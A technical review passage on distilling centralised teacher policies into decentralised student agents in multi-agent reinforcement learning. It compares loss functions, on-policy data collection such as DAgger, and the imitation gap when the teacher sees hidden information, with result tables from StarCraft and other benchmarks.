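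In theory, then, action values preserve the stakes but can obscure the best choice, and probabilities do the opposite. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the closest thing to a direct test. Their teacher lets the agents share their memories during training and, like CTDS, computes a value for each agent's actions. They trained students from this teacher with three losses:

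- squared error on all the values, as in CTDS;
- cross-entropy on the teacher's best action $a_i^*$, which is $-\log \pi_i(a_i^* \mid h_i)$ and rewards the student only for the probability it gives to that action;
- a combination of this cross-entropy with the KL divergence from the teacher's softmax probabilities, as in CTPDE, a method that Pei and colleagues published in 2025.

Squared error did worst. The combined loss reached about the same final win rates as cross-entropy alone, except in 27m_vs_30m, where it did worse. So teaching students the probabilities of the other actions as well as the best action had no visible benefit, unlike in the Atari experiment. Wojtala and colleagues argue that a whole set of values is harder to learn than a single best action, and their results fit that view. The comparison is not perfectly even, since only the combined loss had a million-step warm-up.

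Many robots choose from a continuous range of movements instead of a short list of actions. A deterministic policy then outputs one movement, and the natural loss is the squared distance between the teacher's movement and the student's. This is a different use of squared error from the one in CTDS, because it compares actions and not their values. A stochastic policy usually draws its movement from a normal distribution. If teacher and student have means $m_T$ and $m_S$ and the same fixed spread $\sigma$, the two losses agree up to a constant factor:

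$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(m_T - m_S)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

KL divergence and squared distance differ when the spread of the action distribution can change as well as its mean. In single-agent experiments, *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) reports better results with KL divergence for stochastic policies and with squared distance for deterministic ones.

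### A summary of the global state

A teacher can also pass on some of the information behind its decisions. In *PTDE*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2022) train a network that compresses the global state into a short list of numbers $z_i$ for each agent. The agent's local information sets the weights of this network, so each agent gets its own summary of the same state. The rest of the agent's network combines $z_i$ with the agent's memory and computes the action values.

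Training has two stages. In the first, the agents learn from reward with the true summaries available. In the second, everything learned so far stays fixed, and a small student network learns to predict the summary from local information by reducing

$$\left\lVert f(o_i, a_i^{\text{prev}}, i) - z_i \right\rVert^2$$

The student network takes as input the agent's latest observation, its previous action and its number in the team. The agent also has a memory of its history, but the student network does not use it. The training data come from 100 recorded episodes. At deployment, the predicted summary replaces the true one.

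Chen and colleagues trained for 2 to 10 million steps with three seeds. They report the students' win rate as a percentage of the teacher's, which they call the performance retention ratio. The last column of the table adds the share of the teacher's gain over QMIX that the students keep.

| Battle | QMIX without a teacher | Teacher | Students | Retention ratio | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
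| 3s_vs_5z | 12.8 | 99.2 | 88.7 | 89% | 88% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 58.6 | 80.6 | 69.0 | 86% | 47% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 14.0 | 77.6 | 67.4 | 87% | 84% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 1.2 | 71.2 | 52.4 | 74% | 73% |
| 3s_vs_8z | 35.5 | 99.0 | 57.6 | 58% | 35% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s7z | 0.0 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 89% | 89% |

The two measures are close where QMIX fails on its own, but they differ widely in 5m_vs_6m, where QMIX already wins more than half of its games. The retention ratio there is 86%, even though more than half of what the teacher added is lost.

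In 3s5z_vs_3s7z, QMIX never won, while the students won 63% of games. In one tactic that Chen and colleagues describe, a single fast unit drew five enemies away while the other units defeated the rest of the enemy team. The method also improved MAPPO, which won no games in 3s5z_vs_3s6z without a teacher and 59% with student networks. In five football exercises, the students' win rates were between 81% and 110% of the teacher's. The 110% figure may be due to chance, because results in that exercise varied widely between runs.

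Giving each agent its own summary of the state is important. When Chen and colleagues used the same network to summarise the state for all agents, the teacher won only 2.6% of games in 3s5z_vs_3s6z, less than QMIX won without global information. Simply adding global information to an agent's input can therefore make learning harder.

A summary can include facts that a list of action values leaves out, such as where an unseen enemy is. But the student can only predict what its local information gives some clue about. The loss also weights errors in every part of the summary equally, even parts that don't affect the agent's choice. The rest of the agent's network trains only with true summaries, so it doesn't receive flawed ones until after training.

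### Advantages from a frozen critic

None of the losses so far includes the reward. KD-MARL, which Pavel, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *KD-MARL*, designed for devices with little computing power, brings it in through the teacher's critic. The teacher is a MAPPO team with full observations. After it has finished training, both its policy and its critic $V_T$ stay fixed. For each step in the teacher's recorded games, the critic then gives an estimate of how much better or worse things went than expected:

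$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_T(s_{t+1}) - V_T(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose the critic predicts a total reward of 10, and the team's next move earns 1 and leads to a state worth 8. Ignoring the discount factor, $\delta_t = 1 + 8 - 10 = -1$, so the move was worse than predicted. The advantage $A_t$ adds up such differences over the following steps, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly later steps lose weight. The student raises the probability of recorded actions with positive advantages and lowers it for the others. It needs no critic of its own because it uses these recorded advantages. Its update rule comes from MAPPO and limits how much each update can change the policy.

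Students can learn from the advantages which of the teacher's actions worked out well, which plain copying can't teach them. But the advantages cover only the actions the teacher tried. A policy's advantages also average zero over its own actions, so a teacher that almost always takes the same action in a state provides little contrast to learn from. And the critic estimates the reward that would follow if the teacher kept acting, which may be more than the students can achieve from the same state.

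Pavel and colleagues do not rely on advantages alone. Their full loss adds the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities, a cross-entropy and two terms about coordination. As the formulas stand, the cross-entropy contributes nothing new. It equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that the student cannot change, so it only gives the copying term more weight. One of the coordination terms compares relations between agents:

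$$\sum_{i<k} \left(c_{ik}^{\text{teacher}} - c_{ik}^{\text{student}}\right)^2$$

Here $c_{ik}$ measures the similarity between the internal features of agents $i$ and $k$, as the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. If the teacher represents two agents similarly, the students should too. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Distillation* (Tseng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already used relations between agents' features as a target for students that learned from recorded data. The other coordination term trains each student to keep the role that its counterpart has in the teacher's team.

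The students have 3,960 parameters each, compared with the teacher's 109,880, and receive only part of the usual observation. One marine may receive information only about enemies, and another only about allies. Pavel and colleagues also trained MAPPO agents without a teacher under the same limits. The table gives win rates in percent. In the last two columns, the agents' networks differ in size, and some have fewer than 3,960 parameters.

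| Battle | Teacher | Small MAPPO agents | Small students | MAPPO agents of mixed sizes | Students of mixed sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 98.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 80.3 | 90.4 |
| 8m | 89.9 | 77.8 | 89.0 | 60.1 | 88.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 61.9 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 44.8 | 56.2 |
| 3s5z | 68.3 | 55.7 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 58.2 |

In 5m_vs_6m, the small students kept 95% of the teacher's win rate, but equally small agents without a teacher reached 94% of it, so the teacher added only about half a percentage point. With networks of mixed sizes, it added far more, from 10 points in 3m to 28 in 8m. Much of KD-MARL's benefit therefore seems to come from training very small networks, which was the original purpose of distillation. Pavel and colleagues report no run with only the advantages, or with everything except them, so the contribution of the advantages remains unknown.

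### Exploration rewards

An exploration reward is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Double Distillation Network for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds one based on the global state. A network with fixed random parameters turns each state into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is small for states that have come up often and large for new ones, so it can serve as a measure of novelty. The system adds this error to the team's reward in a randomly chosen part of the training experience.

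Only the teacher receives this bonus. It changes which situations the teacher explores and what it learns there, and it affects the students only through the teacher's outputs. The students learn from three losses that combine channels described above. The first is the squared error on a summary of the global state, with a separate summary for each agent as in PTDE. The second has the form of a KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's action values, which makes sense only after something like a softmax has turned them into probabilities. The third compares features from a middle layer of the two networks.

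The win rates, over six runs, vary widely between battles:

| Battle | Teacher | Students | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 97.0 | 93.2 | 96% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 71.9 | 54.0 | 75% |
| MMM2 | 87.9 | 60.4 | 69% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 87.8 | 40.1 | 46% |

Using all three losses instead of fewer raised the students' win rate from 42.6% to 60.4% in MMM2, but by only one point in 3s_vs_5z.

The evidence for the exploration reward is weaker. Without it, the teacher's win rate was 95.2% in 3s_vs_5z and 78.4% in MMM2. The developers tried five settings for how much of the experience receives this reward. Three lowered the win rate in 3s_vs_5z, and two lowered it slightly in MMM2. The best setting raised the two rates to 97.0% and 87.9%. These results don't show whether the students also benefit.

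The main comparison with other methods has a similar problem. It tests the teacher, which uses the global state while it plays, against methods such as QMIX whose agents have only local views. A better result for the teacher doesn't show that the students also outperform those methods.

### Comparing the channels

Four of these systems have results for 5m_vs_6m, which makes it tempting to rank them:

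| System | Agents without a teacher | Teacher | Students | Retention ratio | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTDS, original test | 21.2 | 66.9 | 48.1 | 72% | 59% |
| CTDS, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 58.6 | 69.8 | 49.0 | 70% | none |
| PTDE | 58.6 | 80.6 | 69.0 | 86% | 47% |
| Double Distillation Network | — | 71.9 | 54.0 | 75% | — |
| KD-MARL | 58.1 | 61.9 | 58.7 | 95% | 15% |

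KD-MARL has the highest retention ratio, followed by PTDE, the Double Distillation Network and the original CTDS. Ranking the methods by the share of the gain kept reverses the order of KD-MARL, PTDE and CTDS, while the Double Distillation Network has no figure for this measure. Neither ranking is much use for comparing the channels, because the tests differ in sight range, network size, training method and the strength of the agents without a teacher. The retention ratio is especially easy to misread, since a teacher that is barely better than ordinary agents will score well on it.

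The comparisons within each paper are more reliable. The original CTDS test, PTDE and KD-MARL each compare the students with agents that have the same local view but no teacher. These comparisons show that a teacher usually helps under the conditions tested, but they can't show which of the teacher's outputs the students should learn from.

Chen and colleagues offer their rerun of CTDS as evidence for training in two stages. In that rerun, the CTDS students won 49.0% of games in 5m_vs_6m, less than QMIX without a teacher. In the much harder 6h_vs_8z, they won 20.4%, compared with 1.2% for QMIX. But PTDE differs from CTDS in its teacher, in what the teacher passes on, and in its training schedule, so any of the three could explain the results.

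The Double Distillation Network paper compares its win rates with figures for CTDS and PTDE that are identical to those in the original papers. The CTDS figures come from tests with a sight range of 2, whereas Hong and colleagues used a sight range of 0 in their main tests of IGM-DA. The two numbers listed for IGM-DA are for two ways of collecting the students' training data, not for a teacher and its students. The paper's conclusion that its system outperforms both CTDS and IGM-DA therefore has little support.

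Pavel and colleagues tested several systems in the same battle, 3s5z, where agents have different partial views. PTDE won 61.6% of games, KD-MARL 58.2%, the method of Tseng and colleagues 54.9% and CTDS 46.1%. PTDE needed about 2.4 times as much computation as KD-MARL. These results are useful for ranking whole systems in this battle, but they don't isolate the effect of the losses because the networks also differ.

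The best evidence for comparing the channels is still the experiment by Wojtala and colleagues, which kept the teacher's design the same and changed the students' loss. It favours learning the best action over learning all the values. A fuller test, which none of these papers contains, would train one teacher, record one set of games and give identical students different losses, including one for a predicted summary and one for advantages alone. It would also have to vary the sight range, because the benefit of action values in the two-door game appears only when an agent lacks information that the teacher has.

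## Whose experience the students learn from

Every copying loss is an average over the situations in the training data, and those situations depend on which policy was acting. In CTDS and KD-MARL, the well-informed teacher acts during training. At deployment the students act instead, and their mistakes lead to situations that the teacher never reached. This mismatch is known as distribution shift. A better loss cannot correct it, because the training data cont

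ain no examples of what to do in those situations.

### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis for a single learner. A task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose the student $\pi$ departs from the teacher $\mu$ with probability $\epsilon$ in situations from the teacher's own runs. If $C$ stands for the expected total cost, then

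$$C(\pi) \le C(\mu) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. This quadratic growth occurs in some problems, so no proof could give a better general bound.

The bound changes if $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations from the student's own runs. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then

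$$C(\pi) \le C(\mu) + uT\epsilon$$

As an example, take a robot that has to follow a marked path and pays 1 for every step it spends off the path. It makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps. A robot that has only copied perfect runs has never seen the ground beside the path, and in the worst case it never gets back. Its expected cost is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1 - 0.999^t)$. A robot that has also learned to return, and so spends only two steps off the path after each mistake, pays far less:

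| Length of task | Robot that never gets back | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ | Robot that returns, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 200 steps | 18.8 | 40 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the first robot's cost but only doubles the second's. This improvement depends on $u$ being small, which means the teacher must be able to recover quickly from a student's mistake. If the path runs along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

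### Letting the students act

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper, collects situations from the student's own runs:

1. The teacher acts, and a first student learns to copy the recordings.
2. The student acts. In every situation it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, but the student's action is the one that counts.
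3. The new situations and the teacher's answers join the old ones, and a new student trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineers keep the student that does best in validation.

The teacher may make some of the decisions in early rounds, because a poor student gets into situations that a better one will never see. The teacher's share of the decisions has to shrink towards zero, and Ross and colleagues report that letting the students make all the decisions after the first round often works best.

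DAgger's guarantee has the form of the second bound, where $\epsilon$ is the error of the best available student over all the situations collected, so better data alone does not close the imitation gap, however many rounds DAgger runs.

Since DAgger usually gives the student more data, a fair test has to hold the amount constant. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, ran such a test with a single robot arm. The arm pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, and it often blocks its own camera. The teacher knew the position of every object. Two students were each trained on 26,373 labelled situations. The one trained only on the teacher's runs succeeded in 66.7% of simulated scenes, and the one trained on situations that students had reached succeeded in 87.8%. The full system succeeded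 in 90.7%, and the teacher in 96.7%.

### One mistake, several agents

In a team, mistakes are more frequent and affect more than the agent that makes them. If each of ten robots makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps, some robot makes one in about every 100. If, in the worst case, any mistake ruins the team's plan for good, the expected number of steps lost out of 100 rises from 4.9 for one robot to about 37 for the team. One robot's mistake also puts the other nine in a situation that is missing from the teacher's recordings.

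Cho, Altundas and Gombolay (2026), in *Interactive Distillation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this drift in two simulated tasks. In MARINE, ships must reach their destinations before running out of fuel, and supply ships can refuel them at sea. In FireCommander, some agents locate fires and others, which can't see the fires, put them out. The researchers compared the situations that a teacher reached with those reached by weak students, which succeeded in 10% to 30% of episodes. The two sets largely overlapped on small maps with three agents but diverged on large maps with ten. Map size and team size increased together, so the comparison does not show how much of the drift came from the larger team.

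The students' mistakes also created situations that the teacher handled badly. When a ship strays and runs out of fuel, a supply ship needs to change its plans and rescue it. The teacher gives the right instruction on small maps, but on the largest maps it often leaves the supply ship idle and sometimes tells ships to sail on without enough fuel. Ships rarely strayed far during the teacher's own training, so it had little experience of rescues. Similarly, weak students in FireCommander let fires spread much further than the teacher was used to, and the teacher then crowded the firefighting agents into a few areas. Under these conditions, DAgger adds a lot of bad advice to the students' training data.

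### CESMA

CESMA, a 2019 system by Lin and colleagues, adapts DAgger to teams of agents using one central expert. The students act together from the start. At each step, the expert takes their combined observations as input and outputs the action each student should have taken. These observations and actions are added to a shared dataset, and each student trains on its own observations and the expert's actions for it.

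Lin and colleagues treat the students as one large network with an unconnected part for each agent, which lets them apply the theory for a single learner. Their bound, $C(\pi) \le C(\mu) + T\epsilon$ plus a constant, holds for at least one of the teams produced during training, given enough rounds. The term $\epsilon$ is the lowest rate, over the situations collected, at which a team's joint action differs from the expert's. A single wrong agent makes the joint action wrong, so if ten agents each err independently in 1% of steps, $\epsilon$ is nearly 10%. The bound omits the factor $u$, which is justified if a wrong action adds no more to $C$ than the disagreement itself, but a collision that ruins the rest of an episode adds much more.

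A second version of the bound replaces $\epsilon$ with $c_p$, a lower limit on the disagreement that partial views make unavoidable. Since $\epsilon$ cannot be smaller than $c_p$, this version follows only if the students copy the teacher as closely as that limit allows.

Lin and colleagues prove that communication removes this penalty if an agent receives different messages whenever the expert would choose different actions for it in situations that otherwise look the same. Agents that send each other their complete observations meet this condition. CESMA learns shorter messages by passing the receiver's copying error back to the sender. For example, if a listener heads for the wrong landmark, training adjusts both the listener's movements and the speaker's message.

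In the main experiment, agents on a plane had to spread out so that each landmark had an agent near it. The expert needed about 50,000 episodes to reach a reward of −350, and the students needed another 7,000 to get above −355. MADDPG, a method with centralised critics, needed from 80,000 to more than 100,000 episodes to do as well. In another test, where the agents differed in size, the large, slow agent copied the expert least accurately.

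Two features of these tasks made them easier for the students. Episodes lasted only 25 steps, which limits how far errors can compound, and in the landmark task each agent could observe everything except the other agents' velocities. The comparison with MADDPG also does not show how much of the saving came from letting the students act and how much came from having an expert at all.

### Tutoring with a gradual handover

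CESMA's expert finishes its training before the students begin. DDCA (Decentralized Distillation of Centralized Agents), the system by Wojtala and colleagues, trains both at once and shifts control from teacher to students as training proceeds. At each step, a random draw decides which of them acts. At training step $t$, the teacher's probability is

$$p_t = \max\left(p_{\min},\; p_{\min}^{\,t/t_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

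For the StarCraft battles, $p_{\min}$ is 1% and $t_{\text{end}}$ comes 72% of the way through training. In a run of 7.5 million steps, the teacher's share falls to a half after about 0.8 million steps and to a tenth after 2.7 million. The draw applies to the whole team, so students practise with other students, not with teammates the teacher controls.

DDCA also changes how the teacher learns. A teacher normally estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the next action it would choose itself. In DDCA, it uses the student's preferred next action half of the time. Suppose a bold move leads to a position worth 10 if the teacher continues but 2 if the student does, while a safe move leads to a position worth 7 in either case. An ordinary teacher prefers the bold move. DDCA's teacher values it at 6 on average and chooses the safe one, which is better advice for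 a student that will have to continue alone. Wojtala and colleagues call this mutual adjustment "tutoring".

Hallway was the hardest test for decentralised agents. Three agents start in corridors of different lengths and must enter a shared space at the same moment. A teacher that knows all three positions can time the entry, but an agent on its own can't see whether the others are ready. The table gives average win rates in percent over five runs. CADP is a method that lets agents share observations in training and gradually removes the links between them.

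| Task | QMIX | CADP | Teacher trained without students | DDCA students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 9.7 | 12.4 | 96.1 | 80.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56.2 | 79.0 | 85.6 | 90.5 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 18.1 | 57.6 | 84.8 | 63.2 |
| zerg_10_vs_11 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 34.8 | 27.9 |

Success in Hallway depended on the two changes, which also made the students choose the same actions as the teacher more often. In 6h_vs_8z, however, the students did better without them. Wojtala and colleagues suspect that the change to the teacher's value estimates was responsible. One possible reason is that a student's poor choices early in training can steer the teacher away from plans that the student could have learned later. Results in that battle varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Performance in Hallway was sensitive to the handover schedule. With the best settings, the students solved it almost perfectly,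 but with several others they solved it in only three runs out of five.

### Training the teacher on the students' mistakes

HINT (Hierarchical INteractive Teacher-based transfer), which Cho and colleagues built for MARINE and FireCommander, deals directly with the teacher's bad advice. In its two-level teacher, a coordinator reads all the agents' observations and gives each agent a subgoal, such as a ship to refuel, and a lower-level policy for each agent carries it out. The conference version of the paper, *Interactive Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Teachers in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports that on the largest maps this teacher succeeded in 98% of MARINE episodes and 96% of FireCommander episodes. MAT and Sable never succeeded in MARINE and stayed below 10% in FireCommander, even with three times the training budget.

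The teacher trains alone first. Training with the students then repeats three steps:

1. The students start an episode, and at a random moment the teacher takes over and finishes it. The teacher learns from the reward in the whole episode, with less weight on student actions that it would rarely choose itself. Only the coordinator changes.
2. The students play complete episodes while the teacher supplies an answer at every step, as in DAgger. After each answer, a simulation lets the teacher play on to the end. The answer goes into the training data only if that simulated episode succeeds.
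3. The students train on these answers, together with a fixed number of the teacher's original demonstrations.

The next table shows what each part adds on the largest maps. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | MARINE | FireCommander |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 15.3 | 28.7 |
| DAgger | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| DAgger with an adapting teacher (step 1) | 23.3 | 28.0 |
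| DAgger with filtered answers (step 2) | 36.7 | 28.7 |
| HINT, with both | 53.3 | 51.3 |

Under DAgger, a teacher that succeeds almost every time when it is in control produced students that succeeded in about a fifth of episodes. In FireCommander, DAgger did no better than plain copying, although its results varied by 13 points between runs. The two remedies worked much better together than alone. On medium-sized MARINE maps, where the teacher can still handle the students' mistakes, DAgger reached 96.7%, and HINT added only two points.

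Cho and colleagues also present the filter as a way to remove advice that depends on information the students lack. But the teacher stays in control during the simulation and keeps its full view, so the filter tests whether the teacher can finish the task from there, not whether the students can. It may keep a move that only works with the teacher's knowledge, and it discards sensible advice in situations that are already lost. The filter also takes a lot of computation. Checking the 200 answers in a full 200-step episode requires about 20,000 simulated steps. Training on the largest MARINE map took 146 hours, compared with 65 for plain copying, and they attribute most of the extra time to filtering and collecting the students' data.

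HINT also beat the other teacher-student systems in these tests, but this is weaker evidence because its students can send each other messages while they act, and those of CTDS, IGM-DA and PTDE can't. Without messages, HINT's students never succeeded on medium-sized FireCommander maps. On the largest MARINE map, PTDE averaged 33.3% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points. Three runs can only produce those figures if one succeeded every time and the other two never did. PTDE's best run was therefore better than HINT's average, and HINT's advantage on that map was that it succeeded more reliably.

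### Teams of language-model agents

On-policy distillation applies the same principle to language models. The student writes, and the teacher only scores each token (a word or part of a word). *MAS-OPD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends this to pairs of agents with different roles, such as a Coder and a Tester, each with its own small model. The two agents work in parallel, receive feedback from the environment on whether their outputs conflict, and revise them for up to four turns. Because the students write everything, each one trains on the drafts and disagreements that its actual partner produces.

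For a token $y_k$ written by the agent in role $i$, the basic training signal is

$$A_k = \log \mu(y_k \mid x_i, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_i(y_k \mid x_i, y_{<k})$$

where $x_i$ is what the agent has read, including its role, and $y_{<k}$ is what it has written so far. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is $\log 0.2 \approx -1.6$, and training makes the token less likely. Averaged over the student's own writing, this reduces the KL divergence with the student placed first.

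A general-purpose teacher could turn both agents into the same generalist. To prevent this, the teacher scores each token a second time as if the other role had written it, and uses the difference between the two scores as an extra signal. Tokens that suit one role better than the other gain or lose weight, while shared skills are unaffected. After training, the pair is less accurate if the two models swap roles.

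In the basic form of MAS-OPD, the teacher reads the same task, feedback and history as the student, plus a description of the role. The teacher may understand the text better, but its scores can't depend on facts missing from the text, so the student never has to imitate a reaction to something hidden from it. However, the teacher also lacks a global view. When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong, and if the conversation doesn't reveal which, the teacher can't reliably guide the two agents towards the right revision.

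The full method relaxes this restriction by also showing the teacher verdicts on earlier turns, from the second turn onwards. An automatic checker produces these verdicts from reference solutions and test results, and the students never see them. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the two versions for students with 1.7 billion parameters. Both versions include the extra signal about roles.

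| Benchmark | Untrained pair | Teacher reads only what the role read | Teacher also reads the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 6.6 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 23.2 | 28.7 | 30.4 |

The restricted teacher provides about three quarters or more of the improvement on both benchmarks. But when the two agents disagree, its students stick to a wrong output more often than the students of the full method, and even more often than the untrained pair. The verdicts reduce this error, but the students must then learn to infer from the raw feedback information the teacher already had.

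The fully trained pair of students, with 4 billion parameters each, outperformed their 14-billion-parameter teacher on all six benchmarks, for example by 20.0% to 16.7% on CodeContests. The teacher worked alone in that comparison, so the result reflects having a partner as well as the training.

Both versions still judge a token only by the probability the teacher assigns it at that point. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), a study of single agents that act over many turns, identifies this as a general limit of on-policy distillation, since the teacher scores each step without information about how the episode ends. The verdicts in MAS-OPD cover only completed turns, so they do not show whether the response the teacher is scoring will lead to a correct answer.

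## When the teacher acts on information the students lack

DAgger collects the teacher's answers in the situations that students reach, but this does not close the imitation gap. A student must respond the same way to two situations it cannot tell apart, even when the teacher answers them differently.

### The student learns an average

Take one agent with local history $h$. Several global states may be compatible with that history. Let $b(s \mid h)$ be the share of the training situations with history $h$ in which the state was $s$. The teacher's average probability for action $a$ is then

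$$\bar\mu(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s \mid h)\, \mu(a \mid s)$$

A student that learns by KL divergence, with the teacher first, has to choose a single distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$ for all these states. The only part of its loss that depends on this choice is

$$-\sum_s b(s \mid h) \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid h) = -\sum_a \bar\mu(a \mid h) \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

The teacher's separate answers have dropped out, and only their average remains. Adding back the part that the student cannot change gives

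$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \bar\mu)\big]}_{\text{fixed}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\mu \,\|\, \pi)}_{\text{zero when } \pi = \bar\mu}$$

Suppose the teacher turns left with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.2 in another, and the two states are equally common. A student that can't tell them apart copies the teacher best by turning left with probability 0.55.

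Squared error works the same way. If the teacher outputs a number or a movement $m(s)$ with average $\bar m$, and the student outputs $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lVert m(s) - x \rVert^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\lVert m(s) - \bar m \rVert^2\big] + \lVert \bar m - x \rVert^2$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out, so the best output is $\bar m$.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the result for action probabilities under the name "policy averaging". Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, a paper on language models, add that the fixed term equals the mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden information. This measures how much someone who knows only $h$ could learn about the hidden information by watching the teacher act. In the game with two doors, it is $\log 2$, or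 about 0.69, for agent 2, and training can't push that agent's loss any lower. A smaller student network has the same target, although it may approximate the average less well.

If the student comes first in the KL divergence, the best student policy is instead the geometric mean of the teacher's action distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. This favours actions that have a reasonable probability under the teacher in every state compatible with what the student observes. If two such states are equally likely and the teacher has opposite preferences in them, the student still chooses at random.

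### A teacher that never listens

In the two-door game, the teacher's demonstrations included the best action for agent 2, but in the tiger problem they leave out the student's best first action, which is to listen. In the version that Li and colleagues use, called TigerDoor, opening the correct door earns 1, opening the wrong one earns 0, and listening costs 0.1 but reveals which door is correct. The teacher already knows which door is correct, so it opens that door at once and earns 1. Its student learns to open each door with probability one half and earns 0.5 on average. An agent that listens first earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

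Only 0.1 of the student's shortfall is therefore unavoidable, and the other 0.4 comes from copying the teacher. The teacher gives listening a probability of zero in both states, so the average is also zero. DAgger would not change this, because the teacher's action at the start would still be to open a door. If a student happened to listen, though, it would learn from the teacher's next action how to use what it heard.

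If the student instead copies the teacher's action values, as in CTDS, it listens and earns 0.9. The teacher values the correct door at 1, the wrong door at 0 and listening at 0.9, since it would open the correct door afterwards. Averaged over the two states, each door is worth 0.5 and listening is worth 0.9. The student's success is partly luck, because the teacher's values are calculated as if the teacher will also make the next decision. Suppose the agent could also wait, which would reduce its reward by 0.05 and give it no information. The teacher would value waiting at 0.95, so a student that copied its values would wait forever.

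Weihs and colleagues describe a case in which copying the teacher is worse than doing nothing. An agent faces four doors. The first hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a long code that is the same in every episode. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2, and their positions change each episode. The teacher knows the positions, so it earns 2 and has no reason to demonstrate the code. Its student, which can't see the positions, picks one of the three at random and loses 0.67 on average, while an agent that had learned the code would earn 1 every time.

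The gap can also appear as wasted time. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a line and looks for a goal at one of the two ends. Suppose the line reaches 10 cells in each direction and the agent sees one cell to either side. The teacher walks straight to the goal in 10 steps. The best student picks a direction, walks until it can see the end and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A student that copies the averaged teacher moves left or right at random until it sees an end, which takes 81 steps on average, and then needs another 10 on average to reach the goal.

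That calculation assumes that the agent's earlier moves contain no clue about the goal. But they do contain one if the teacher collected the training data, because a teacher that has just moved right must have a goal on the right. A student with memory then learns to keep going in whichever direction it started. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the latching effect. The student no longer wanders, but it reaches the wrong end in half of its runs, and the teacher's data contain no example of turning back. The weights $b(s \mid h)$ depend on who acted during training, and neither choice gives the best policy here.

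### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

Feng and colleagues study an extreme case, in which the teacher and student start as copies of the same language model. The student writes an answer, choosing each token from the preceding text alone. The teacher then computes its own probabilities for each token with access to a reference solution and the student's complete attempt, including the text after that token.

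They prove that such a teacher can succeed every time and still have no effect on its student. The proof uses a task in which the answer is a string of $T$ bits, and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are equal:

1. The untrained student picks each bit by a fair coin toss, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$. For 10 bits, that is about 0.2%.
2. The teacher looks up the last bit of the student's attempt and gives that bit a probability of 1 at every position. When it writes its own answer this way, all the bits are equal and it always succeeds.
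3. At each position, the student has not yet written the last bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The teacher's average is therefore one half for each, exactly what the student already does.

The divergence between teacher and student is $\log 2$ at every position, and all of it comes from the fixed term. Neither a teacher's success rate nor a large difference between its outputs and the student's therefore guarantees any amount of improvement in the student.

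The result depends on training with the student's own attempts. A student that copied the teacher's complete strings would choose the first bit at random and repeat it for the rest of the string. This latching would pass every time, although it left the agent on the line stranded at the wrong end.

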